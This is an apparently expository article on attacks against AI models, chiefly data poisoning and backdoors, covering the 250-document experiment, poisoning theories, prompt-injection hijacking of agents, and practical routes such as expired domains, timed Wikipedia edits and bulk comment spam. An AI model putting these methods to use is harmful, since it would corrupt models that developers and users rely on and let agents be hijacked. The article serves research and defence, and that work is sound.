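# Data Poisoning, Model Extraction and Inference-Time Attacks on AI Models, and the Red-Teaming of Undisclosed Systems

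## What counts as an attack on an AI model, and how much can a tester see?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These attacks exploit the learning itself, rather than faulty code or a stolen password as in a conventional break-in. They fall into three families. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine its behaviour) or to build another model that copies its abilities. Inference-time attacks work through the inputs to a trained model and leave its weights unchanged.

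Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. How much a red team can find depends partly on what the developer lets it see, and the developers of the strongest models now let outsiders see very little.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 100-2, whose current edition was published in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as the taxonomy is titled, contrasts the field with cryptography, where researchers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them. Most of what is known about a model's security therefore comes from measurements, which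 depend on who made them and how.

### From web crawl to agent

Language models are trained on text, most of it scraped from the web, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 520 billion parameters efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens. To get that much text, developers collect it from a wide range of sources, and they filter it by machine because no team can read it all. Anyone who can publish on a page that the developer's crawler visits, or buy the expired web address of such a page, may be able to get text into the training set.

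A pretrained model continues text, and it has learned harmful behaviours along with useful ones. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022. People first wrote example answers for it to imitate. They then compared alternative answers, and a second model learned from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The datasets for these steps are far smaller than a web crawl and of better quality, but developers sometimes gather them from many contributors, and a malicious contributor can poison them too.

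The next stage is release, when some developers publish the weights and others keep them on their own servers and offer an API, an interface through which outsiders send inputs and receive outputs. Every customer of an API can query the model at length, which is enough for some kinds of extraction, and can try jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model on their own examples, so an attacker can change its behaviour without seeing the weights. Companies that build products on someone else's model also risk inheriting anything that the supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, planted in the weights.

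The last step is the agent, in which software around the model carries out what the model writes, for example by opening a web page or running a command, and feeds the result back to the model as further input. An attacker can then use prompt injection, which means leaving instructions in an email, a file or a web page for an agent to read, without talking to the model directly. This works because developers combine their trusted instructions and the untrusted material for the task in one text, as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains. Nothing in the architecture reliably marks where the instructions end.

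Deceiving an agent can also do more harm than deceiving a chatbot, because someone still has to act on the chatbot's bad text. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a deceived agent may open files, retrieve credentials, execute code or move money before any human reviewer steps in.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

NIST sorts attacks by the property they violate. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its intended purpose and serve the attacker's. An attack on privacy leaks personal data or steals the model's own secrets, such as its weights or architecture. Traditional security taxonomies use the term "confidentiality", but researchers in this field came to use "privacy" for both kinds of attack. For generative models,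 NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

Extraction is an attack on confidentiality, but it is often a step towards other attacks, which an attacker can make much stronger after recovering the weights. Poisoning mostly damages integrity. Its best-known form is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the attacker must influence both the training data and, later, what the model reads. Poisoned data can also attack availability by degrading the model for everybody, and a backdoor whose trigger switches off refusals enables misuse. Hostile inputs can cause harm in all of these categories. An injected instruction may redirect an agent's work, leak the user's documents or waste the system's computation. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, and the harm falls on third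 parties.

Since the same technique can serve such different ends, security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, one attacker can edit a few hundred web pages, doesn't know which of them a developer will crawl, and wants a future model to recommend his product. Another has an ordinary API account, can change only her own prompts, and wants a cheap copy of the model. A third controls a single web page, knows that shopping agents visit it, and wants one of them to hand over a credit card number. A defence that stops one of these attackers may not stop the other two.

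The attacker's knowledge deserves particular care in a threat model because it can greatly change a test result. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) on simulated office tasks. The strongest attack already in the benchmark hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks specifically for the same model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they had not used to design the attacks.

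Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the threat model for jailbreaks as a triple (s, D, C). Here s is the criterion for whether a response counts as the undesirable behaviour, D is a probability distribution over attack goals, meaning the harmful requests the attacker might make, and C is the set of conditions, including information, resources and constraints. In an actual test, the tester has to replace s with an automatic judge and D with a finite list of requests, and either may be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published list of "harmful" prompts included questions about how to use adult dating apps. Answering these questions violates nobody's policy, yet the study counted an answer as a successful attack.

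### Four levels of access, and three kinds of disclosure

What the attacker knows has a counterpart in what the tester may see. Testers distinguish four levels of access.

| Access | What the tester has | Something the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Put a malicious instruction in an email, let an agent process the mailbox, and count how often it obeys |
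| Grey-box | Some internals too, such as logits or activations, or permission to fine-tune | Read the logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, to see how narrowly a refusal won out over an answer |
| White-box | Weights, architecture and activations | Calculate which small change to an input would do most to weaken a refusal, and search in that direction |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs or internal test results | Search the training data for planted documents |

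NIST counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access, but treating it separately is more practical for testers, since a developer can grant either without the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for giving independent auditors deep but secured access, also separates the two. It puts sampling with logits, fine-tuning, model internals and weights under system access, and training documentation, evaluation results and logs under system information. It also lists a variant of the model with minimal safety measures. Without that variant, a tester who wants to know whether a model is capable of something dangerous may only learn that it refuses.

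A developer's public disclosures are separate from the access it gives a tester, and the words "open" and "closed" obscure the differences among at least three situations.

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone, including an attacker, can download them and have white-box access. Zhang and colleagues observe that a cloud provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not cover a model running on a private computer, and that light fine-tuning can remove much of the safety training. However, the companies have not released the full training data, so a tester who suspects poisoning can examine every weight but cannot search that data for poisoned documents.

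OpenAI described InstructGPT's training method in a paper but did not release the weights. A reader could learn what each stage did and train a similar model, but could not inspect the one customers were using. Knowing the training method helps a tester guess where the weak points are, but without the weights the tester cannot check those guesses by examining the model's internals.

For many of today's strongest systems, outsiders can see only the outputs and whatever the developer chooses to report. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

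Outputs alone may not show which model produced them. Fable, the generally available version of Mythos, is the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the latest release. When independent organisations tried to benchmark Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts, and the system passed others to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). A black-box tester in that position measures the filters, routing and model together, and cannot easily tell which of them caused a given result. The developer's own figures may describe a different configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports agent safety tests that the company ran without the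 additional safeguards it applies in production.

### Counting successes

Most results in this field are attack success rates. Sometimes this means the share of attempts that succeed. For example, CAISI reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The published rates are successful attempts divided by all attempts. Jailbreak studies more often count goals rather than attempts. A researcher takes, say, 100 harmful requests, allows up to K responses for each, and scores a request as a success if any response passes the judge.

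The number of tries, K, can matter more than the attack. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the gap in a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods, on a Llama 2 model from 2023, to this effect. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. They also sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very random sampling setting. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests, a higher rate than most of the elaborate jailbreaks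 had achieved in an earlier study of the same model.

Real systems depart from the formula. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, very strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would give about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The most likely explanation is that the average mixes easy targets, which succumb within a few attempts, with hard ones, against which repetition does little. CAISI's older experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, but it would have reached almost 100% if every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success.

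The right success rate to use depends on the threat model. An attacker with an API account can repeat a request many times, so the chance of at least one success matters most. An attacker who gets one email in front of one agent has closer to one try, but if he sends the email to ten thousand people, even a low success rate will produce many victims. Averaging across tasks also hides differences in severity. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

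An attack's success rate also means little unless the reader knows how the responses were judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases scored these attacks at 96.0%, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were scored them at 2.7%. In many cases the model under attack had just translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker. The tested models were small and open-weight, and the gap may well be narrower for other models.

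Developers do not report these figures in the same way. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at one, ten and a hundred attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x.

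## How much poisoned data does it take to plant a backdoor?

An attacker who can plant text on a few hundred web pages controls a tiny share of a training set of trillions of tokens. If a backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are nearly impossible for this attacker to backdoor, because the amount of planted text must grow with the training set. If it requires a fixed number of documents, a larger training set doesn't make the attack harder. Researchers studying pretraining poisoning had generally assumed a fixed percentage until an experiment in October 2025 suggested a fixed number.

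### How a model learns a backdoor

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg introduced the backdoor attack in *BadNets* (2017), according to Seddik and Seddik's *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026). In the classic version for image classifiers, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigns images with the pattern to that class. It still classifies ordinary images correctly, so the usual accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor.

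Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. For a training set of N examples, some clean and some poisoned, the average loss of a model with weights θ is

L(θ) = (1/N) × [ Σ_clean ℓ(θ; x) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(θ; x) ]

where ℓ(θ; x) is the loss on a single example x. At first sight the percentage ought to decide the outcome, since the poisoned sum is a tiny part of the total. But the two sums hardly conflict. A model can make both small by behaving normally without the trigger and abnormally with it. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) accordingly treats the backdoor as a "secondary task" that the model learns alongside its main one.

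A toy model shows why clean data does little to oppose the planted association. Suppose the model's tendency to misbehave is a score b + v·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight b is a general inclination to misbehave, and v is the extra effect of the trigger. Each training example changes a weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the score. A poisoned example pushes both b and v up. A clean example pushes b down but leaves v unchanged because t is 0, so v stays the same however many clean examples are added.

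Clean data also dilutes the poison less than the factor 1/N suggests. Developers update the weights after every batch of examples, and in pretraining they often go through most of the data only once. With the same batch size and learning rate, a poisoned document gives v one push of about the same strength whether the run lasts a thousand batches or a million, because extra clean data adds batches without poison.

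In real networks, no weight is used only for the trigger, so training on clean text can weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour before the next poisoned document appears. However, a rare trigger that always precedes the same behaviour is easy to learn. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than benign ones.

### The 250-document experiment

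Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the two assumptions in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each amount, for a total of 72 models.

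The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens. The researchers distributed these documents uniformly at random through the training data. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was by then visibly incoherent.

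The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and by the end of training with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 500, models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after they had seen the same number of poisoned documents.

A poisoned document averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens on which the smallest model normally trained, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model. In an earlier study of pretraining poisoning, by Yiming Zhang and others in 2024, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the largest model here, which has 13 billion parameters, that share would be 260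 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of this length.

Since the models and their datasets grew together, two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models learn more from each example, which would help the attacker, while extra clean text might hinder the attack. The runs on half and double the usual data help separate these effects because they varied the clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the results stayed similar. But these runs covered only the two smaller model sizes, so the effects could still have cancelled out in the larger models.

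### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Gibberish is a crude outcome, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed pretraining from a published halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned text mixed in. They varied the share of poisoned sequences from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences switched language about equally often, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

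The model needed somewhat more poisoned sequences in total when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. They suspect that success depends on how many weight updates include poison, and a crowded batch uses many sequences in one update. They also fed batches made entirely of poison to Pythia checkpoints from three points in the original training run, one about a quarter of the way through and another almost at the end. All three reached a high attack success rate (here, the share of triggered outputs that switch to German) after four batches. The amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference, but four batches of 1,024 sequences contain over 4,000 poisoned sequences. The figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour and one training set-up.

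Results were similar for fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. How often the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the total dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, and usually when a similar phrase replaced the trigger.

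The researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's fine-tuning API. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000). According to the curve they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, but they caution that other curves could fit the same points.

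The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples pushed the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo past 80%, while at the lowest it took 90. Outside attackers don't usually know the learning rate, so they can't calculate how many examples they need and would have to plant many extra.

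### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

In some cases clean data even helps the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of test prompts containing the name and to none of the others. Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

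This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated output, but diluting poisoned data with clean data also strengthened a backdoor without this effect. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled digits from 5 to 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried it in training, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

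The toy score b + v·t helps to make sense of this. In a purely poisoned dataset the trigger is always present, so nothing in the data separates b from v, and the model can put the new behaviour down to the task (writing number lists, say) instead of the trigger. The behaviour then fails to appear in an ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples of the same task rule out that explanation and leave the trigger as the only one. Clarke and colleagues write the strength of the backdoor in a simple regression model as

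L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values they use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. As clean data grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share.

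A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself may find nothing wrong with it. But the result from Clarke and colleagues may not carry over to pretraining, because they used small models and, for the language models, almost entirely fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. Once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The 13-billion-parameter run by Souly and colleagues had only about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

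### Theories that count in percentages

Two theoretical papers from 2026 use the share of training data that is poisoned as the basic quantity. Seddik and Seddik ask how strong a trigger must be for a given poisoned share, π. In their model, the attacker shifts some training inputs by a distance α, the trigger's strength, in a fixed direction and relabels them. This changes the weights of a linear classifier, which can't learn new features, by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input is also shifted by α, so the trigger's effect grows with πα². A model with one trainable quadratic feature can turn that feature into a trigger detector, whose effect grows with πα⁴. If the attacker cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger against the linear model but only 10 times stronger against the quadratic one.

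Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count. It helps explain why so little poison is enough, but it doesn't yield a constant count. If the trigger's strength stays the same, πα⁴ stays the same only if π does, so the number of poisoned examples must still grow in proportion to the dataset. The mismatch probably arises because clean inputs in their model vary at random in every direction, including the trigger's. Their clean data therefore contains faint traces of the trigger, which oppose the association, while ordinary text contains no traces of a phrase that never occurs in it. Their experiments also used much higher doses, from 1% to 36% of the images in one class.

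Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, address a different outcome, namely how much poison harms the model's predictions of clean text. They define the damage at poison rate ε as

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε)/P_clean − 1

where both P's are perplexities on clean text, one from a poisoned model and one from a matching clean model. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text mixed with triggered gibberish or triggered switches to French. The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, in which the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and over the course of training.

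Fractional exponents are surprising here because the damage should grow as ε² if the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at its minimum. In that case, poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that movement. To get a different exponent, Halder and colleagues need data in which rare examples carry much of the information, along with a cutoff that limits the influence of extreme examples. A high cutoff preserves more of the information from rare clean examples, but it also gives each poisoned example more influence. The best cutoff depends on ε, which produces the fractional exponent.

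They solve this exactly for a form of linear regression in which the probability of an example larger than t falls as t^(−q). The exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

- With a fixed ratio of parameters to examples, the damage at the best cutoff grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). Only a few clean examples bear on each parameter, so one poisoned example can throw it far off.
- With examples vastly outnumbering parameters, it grows as ε^(2−2/q). Every parameter then has many clean examples to dilute the poison.

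For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 in the first regime and 100 in the second. Simulations of the regression model matched both predictions, but extending them to language models requires further assumptions, which Halder and colleagues state.

The experiments by Halder and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict the claim that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor, because the power laws they report describe performance on clean text, not how often the trigger works. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, their share of the dataset, ε, shrinks as the dataset grows, and under any power law with a positive exponent, the damage to performance on clean text shrinks too. The backdoor would keep working while its side effects became harder to notice. However, Halder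 and colleagues warn that their law may not hold at very small poison rates.

### How far the constant count extends

The evidence for a constant count comes mainly from behaviours that are easy to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour needs more poison, and a later experiment suggests that it may. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned data could make an agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs, on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. However, success was measured after clean post-training, unlike in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. With 50,000 documents and a rare phrase as the trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 0.6% of test prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither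 the number of documents nor their share of the data explains that pattern. These were single runs, so some of it may be noise.

Poison without a trigger may also follow a different rule. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports attempts to make models favour one named entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. Clean text about the same entities presumably counteracts this kind of poison directly. But these results come from a single model size, so they can't separate the effect of the poison's share of the training data from that of its absolute amount.

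Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the models gradually switched to German less often, at a pace that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Training that directly contradicted the backdoor, by pairing German questions with English answers, brought the success rate close to zero on Pythia and, after 100 such examples, below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo. The developer in this test knew which behaviour to correct, a considerable advantage over a real developer facing an unknown backdoor.

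The largest model in the experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the 11 trillion in NIST's example. In a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the total.

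## How could an outsider get poisoned data into a model?

In most poisoning experiments, the researcher adds the poison directly to the training data. An outsider who wants to plant 250 documents must instead put them on the web where a developer will collect them, and the documents then have to survive the cleaning that comes before training. The outsider could also offer developers a poisoned dataset or trained model to download.

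### Expired addresses and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to work out two such routes in detail. One route exploits how many large image datasets are distributed. For reasons of copyright, privacy and storage, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and each developer downloads the images afresh. When a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the list.

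At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of its 408 million captioned images. The attack needs far fewer. When researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model misclassified a chosen picture as the class the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

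Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these lists by buying several lapsed domains from each of ten datasets. They answered every request with an error message and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other route suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and an edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that copy even after the page is reverted. In 2022 the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They used these estimates and records of how long reversions take to calculate that well-timed edits could have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied,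 the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expected account bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

### Comment sections

Both routes depend on knowing which pages a dataset uses. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset, and most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In July 2026, Victoria Graf and colleagues published *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which examines how an attacker could poison this larger part by posting comments in bulk on other people's websites, without knowing which pages a developer will use.

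They split the chance that a planted comment reaches the training set into three factors. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages sampled from a late-2025 crawl. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that still carried a planted comment, 5.5% passed the rules and classifiers that Dolma 3's developers use to discard repetitive, non-English or low-quality documents. Multiplied together, these give

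P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset therefore needs about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for automated posting.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. The 3.4% includes comment sections that require an account, and Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without one. On the other hand, most of the 190,000 attempts go to pages that have no comment section at all, and an attacker could skip those. Assuming the same survival rates throughout, their figures give the following range:

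| Pages the attacker tries | Chance of inclusion per attempt | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page, counting every comment section as usable | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Any crawled page, counting only sections that need no account | 0.03% | about 820,000 |
| Only pages where the attacker can post | 4.0% | about 6,300 |

All three rows leave out moderation. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages, so no spam filter or site owner screened their planted comments. They also posted comments to their own test sites, and those comments remained intact after text extraction. The rows also depend on the developer's crawler visiting the page and on the developer filtering data as Dolma 3's team did, though commercial developers don't publish their filters.

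The 190,000 figure is also not a reliable estimate of what a backdoor requires, because the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would be enough.

Text in advertisements, which an attacker could place on many sites at once simply by paying, does not seem to reach the crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in it and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 93% were empty placeholders, because this kind of crawler saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the code that fetches the advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held a separate frame. Browsers isolate these frames from the surrounding page,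 so the advertiser's words never entered the page's text. The few slots with readable text contained automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which stops some kinds of poison much better than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages for each type of attack. Random characters used in gibberish backdoors survived in 1.2% of pages. When the poison was a harmful answer paired with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, which leaves the attacker without a working backdoor. Claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so false or slanted claims written in ordinary sentences get through.

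### What the planted claims did

Graf and colleagues tested how slanted claims in training data affect models. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that repeatedly favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model without a preference would score 50%. The largest model scored 52.5% after clean training, 63.7% when 0.001% of its training tokens were poisoned, and 71.5% when 0.1% were.

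The larger models help show whether the effect of poison without a trigger depends on its share of the data or its amount. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share means more poisoned text for a larger model. At a share of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the preference rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000, and the preference rose by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The effect therefore followed the amount of poison closely even though the shares differed tenfold, much as with backdoors. However, the larger model may also have learned more from each claim, which would hide some of the effect of dilution, and every figure averages only three pairs of companies.

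At about 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens is about 5,700 comments. With a 0.13% chance of inclusion, changing a model's opinion this way would take over four million attempts, far more than 190,000.

Most of the change then disappeared in post-training, when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on poison-free chat and safety examples. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. These figures are for claims written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter can easily recognise. When the claims had no user and assistant labels, the largest model showed no remaining preference after fine-tuning. The measurements compare the probabilities of prepared sentences, so they don't show how often a user would see the bias in an actual answer.

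### Shared datasets and model files

An attacker who targets post-training avoids most of these losses, because the poison arrives after pretraining. Developers of agents are particularly exposed because they train on recordings of agents carrying out tasks, which are so laborious to produce that developers often borrow them. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes recordings to an open dataset that developers trust. These recordings pair a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. An attacker can also work indirectly, by planting instructions on web pages that an agent will visit while someone is recording it. When the agent obeys, the developer saves the recording as an example of good work, without having accepted a file from the attacker.

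*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, discusses how a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead an agent that writes and runs code to execute an attacker's commands. *Kerkoporta* (2026), from the same month, tests small Qwen models inside three coding-agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. It records separately whether the model attempts the malicious step and whether the whole attack works, because a backdoored model may recognise its trigger and still write a command that fails. It also compares the poisoned model with a clean one on ordinary programming tasks, since users would soon stop using a model that had become worse at its job.

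Anyone who distributes a model file controls all of its training and has no filters to get past. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed that she could poison an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Paxton-Fear is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the software security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). The news aggregator ThreatCluster reports that she used ten training examples and created a backdoor that let an attacker run code remotely. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE similarly describes fine-tuning five open-weight models with different architectures to insert malicious code only when the model is working on particular software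 projects.

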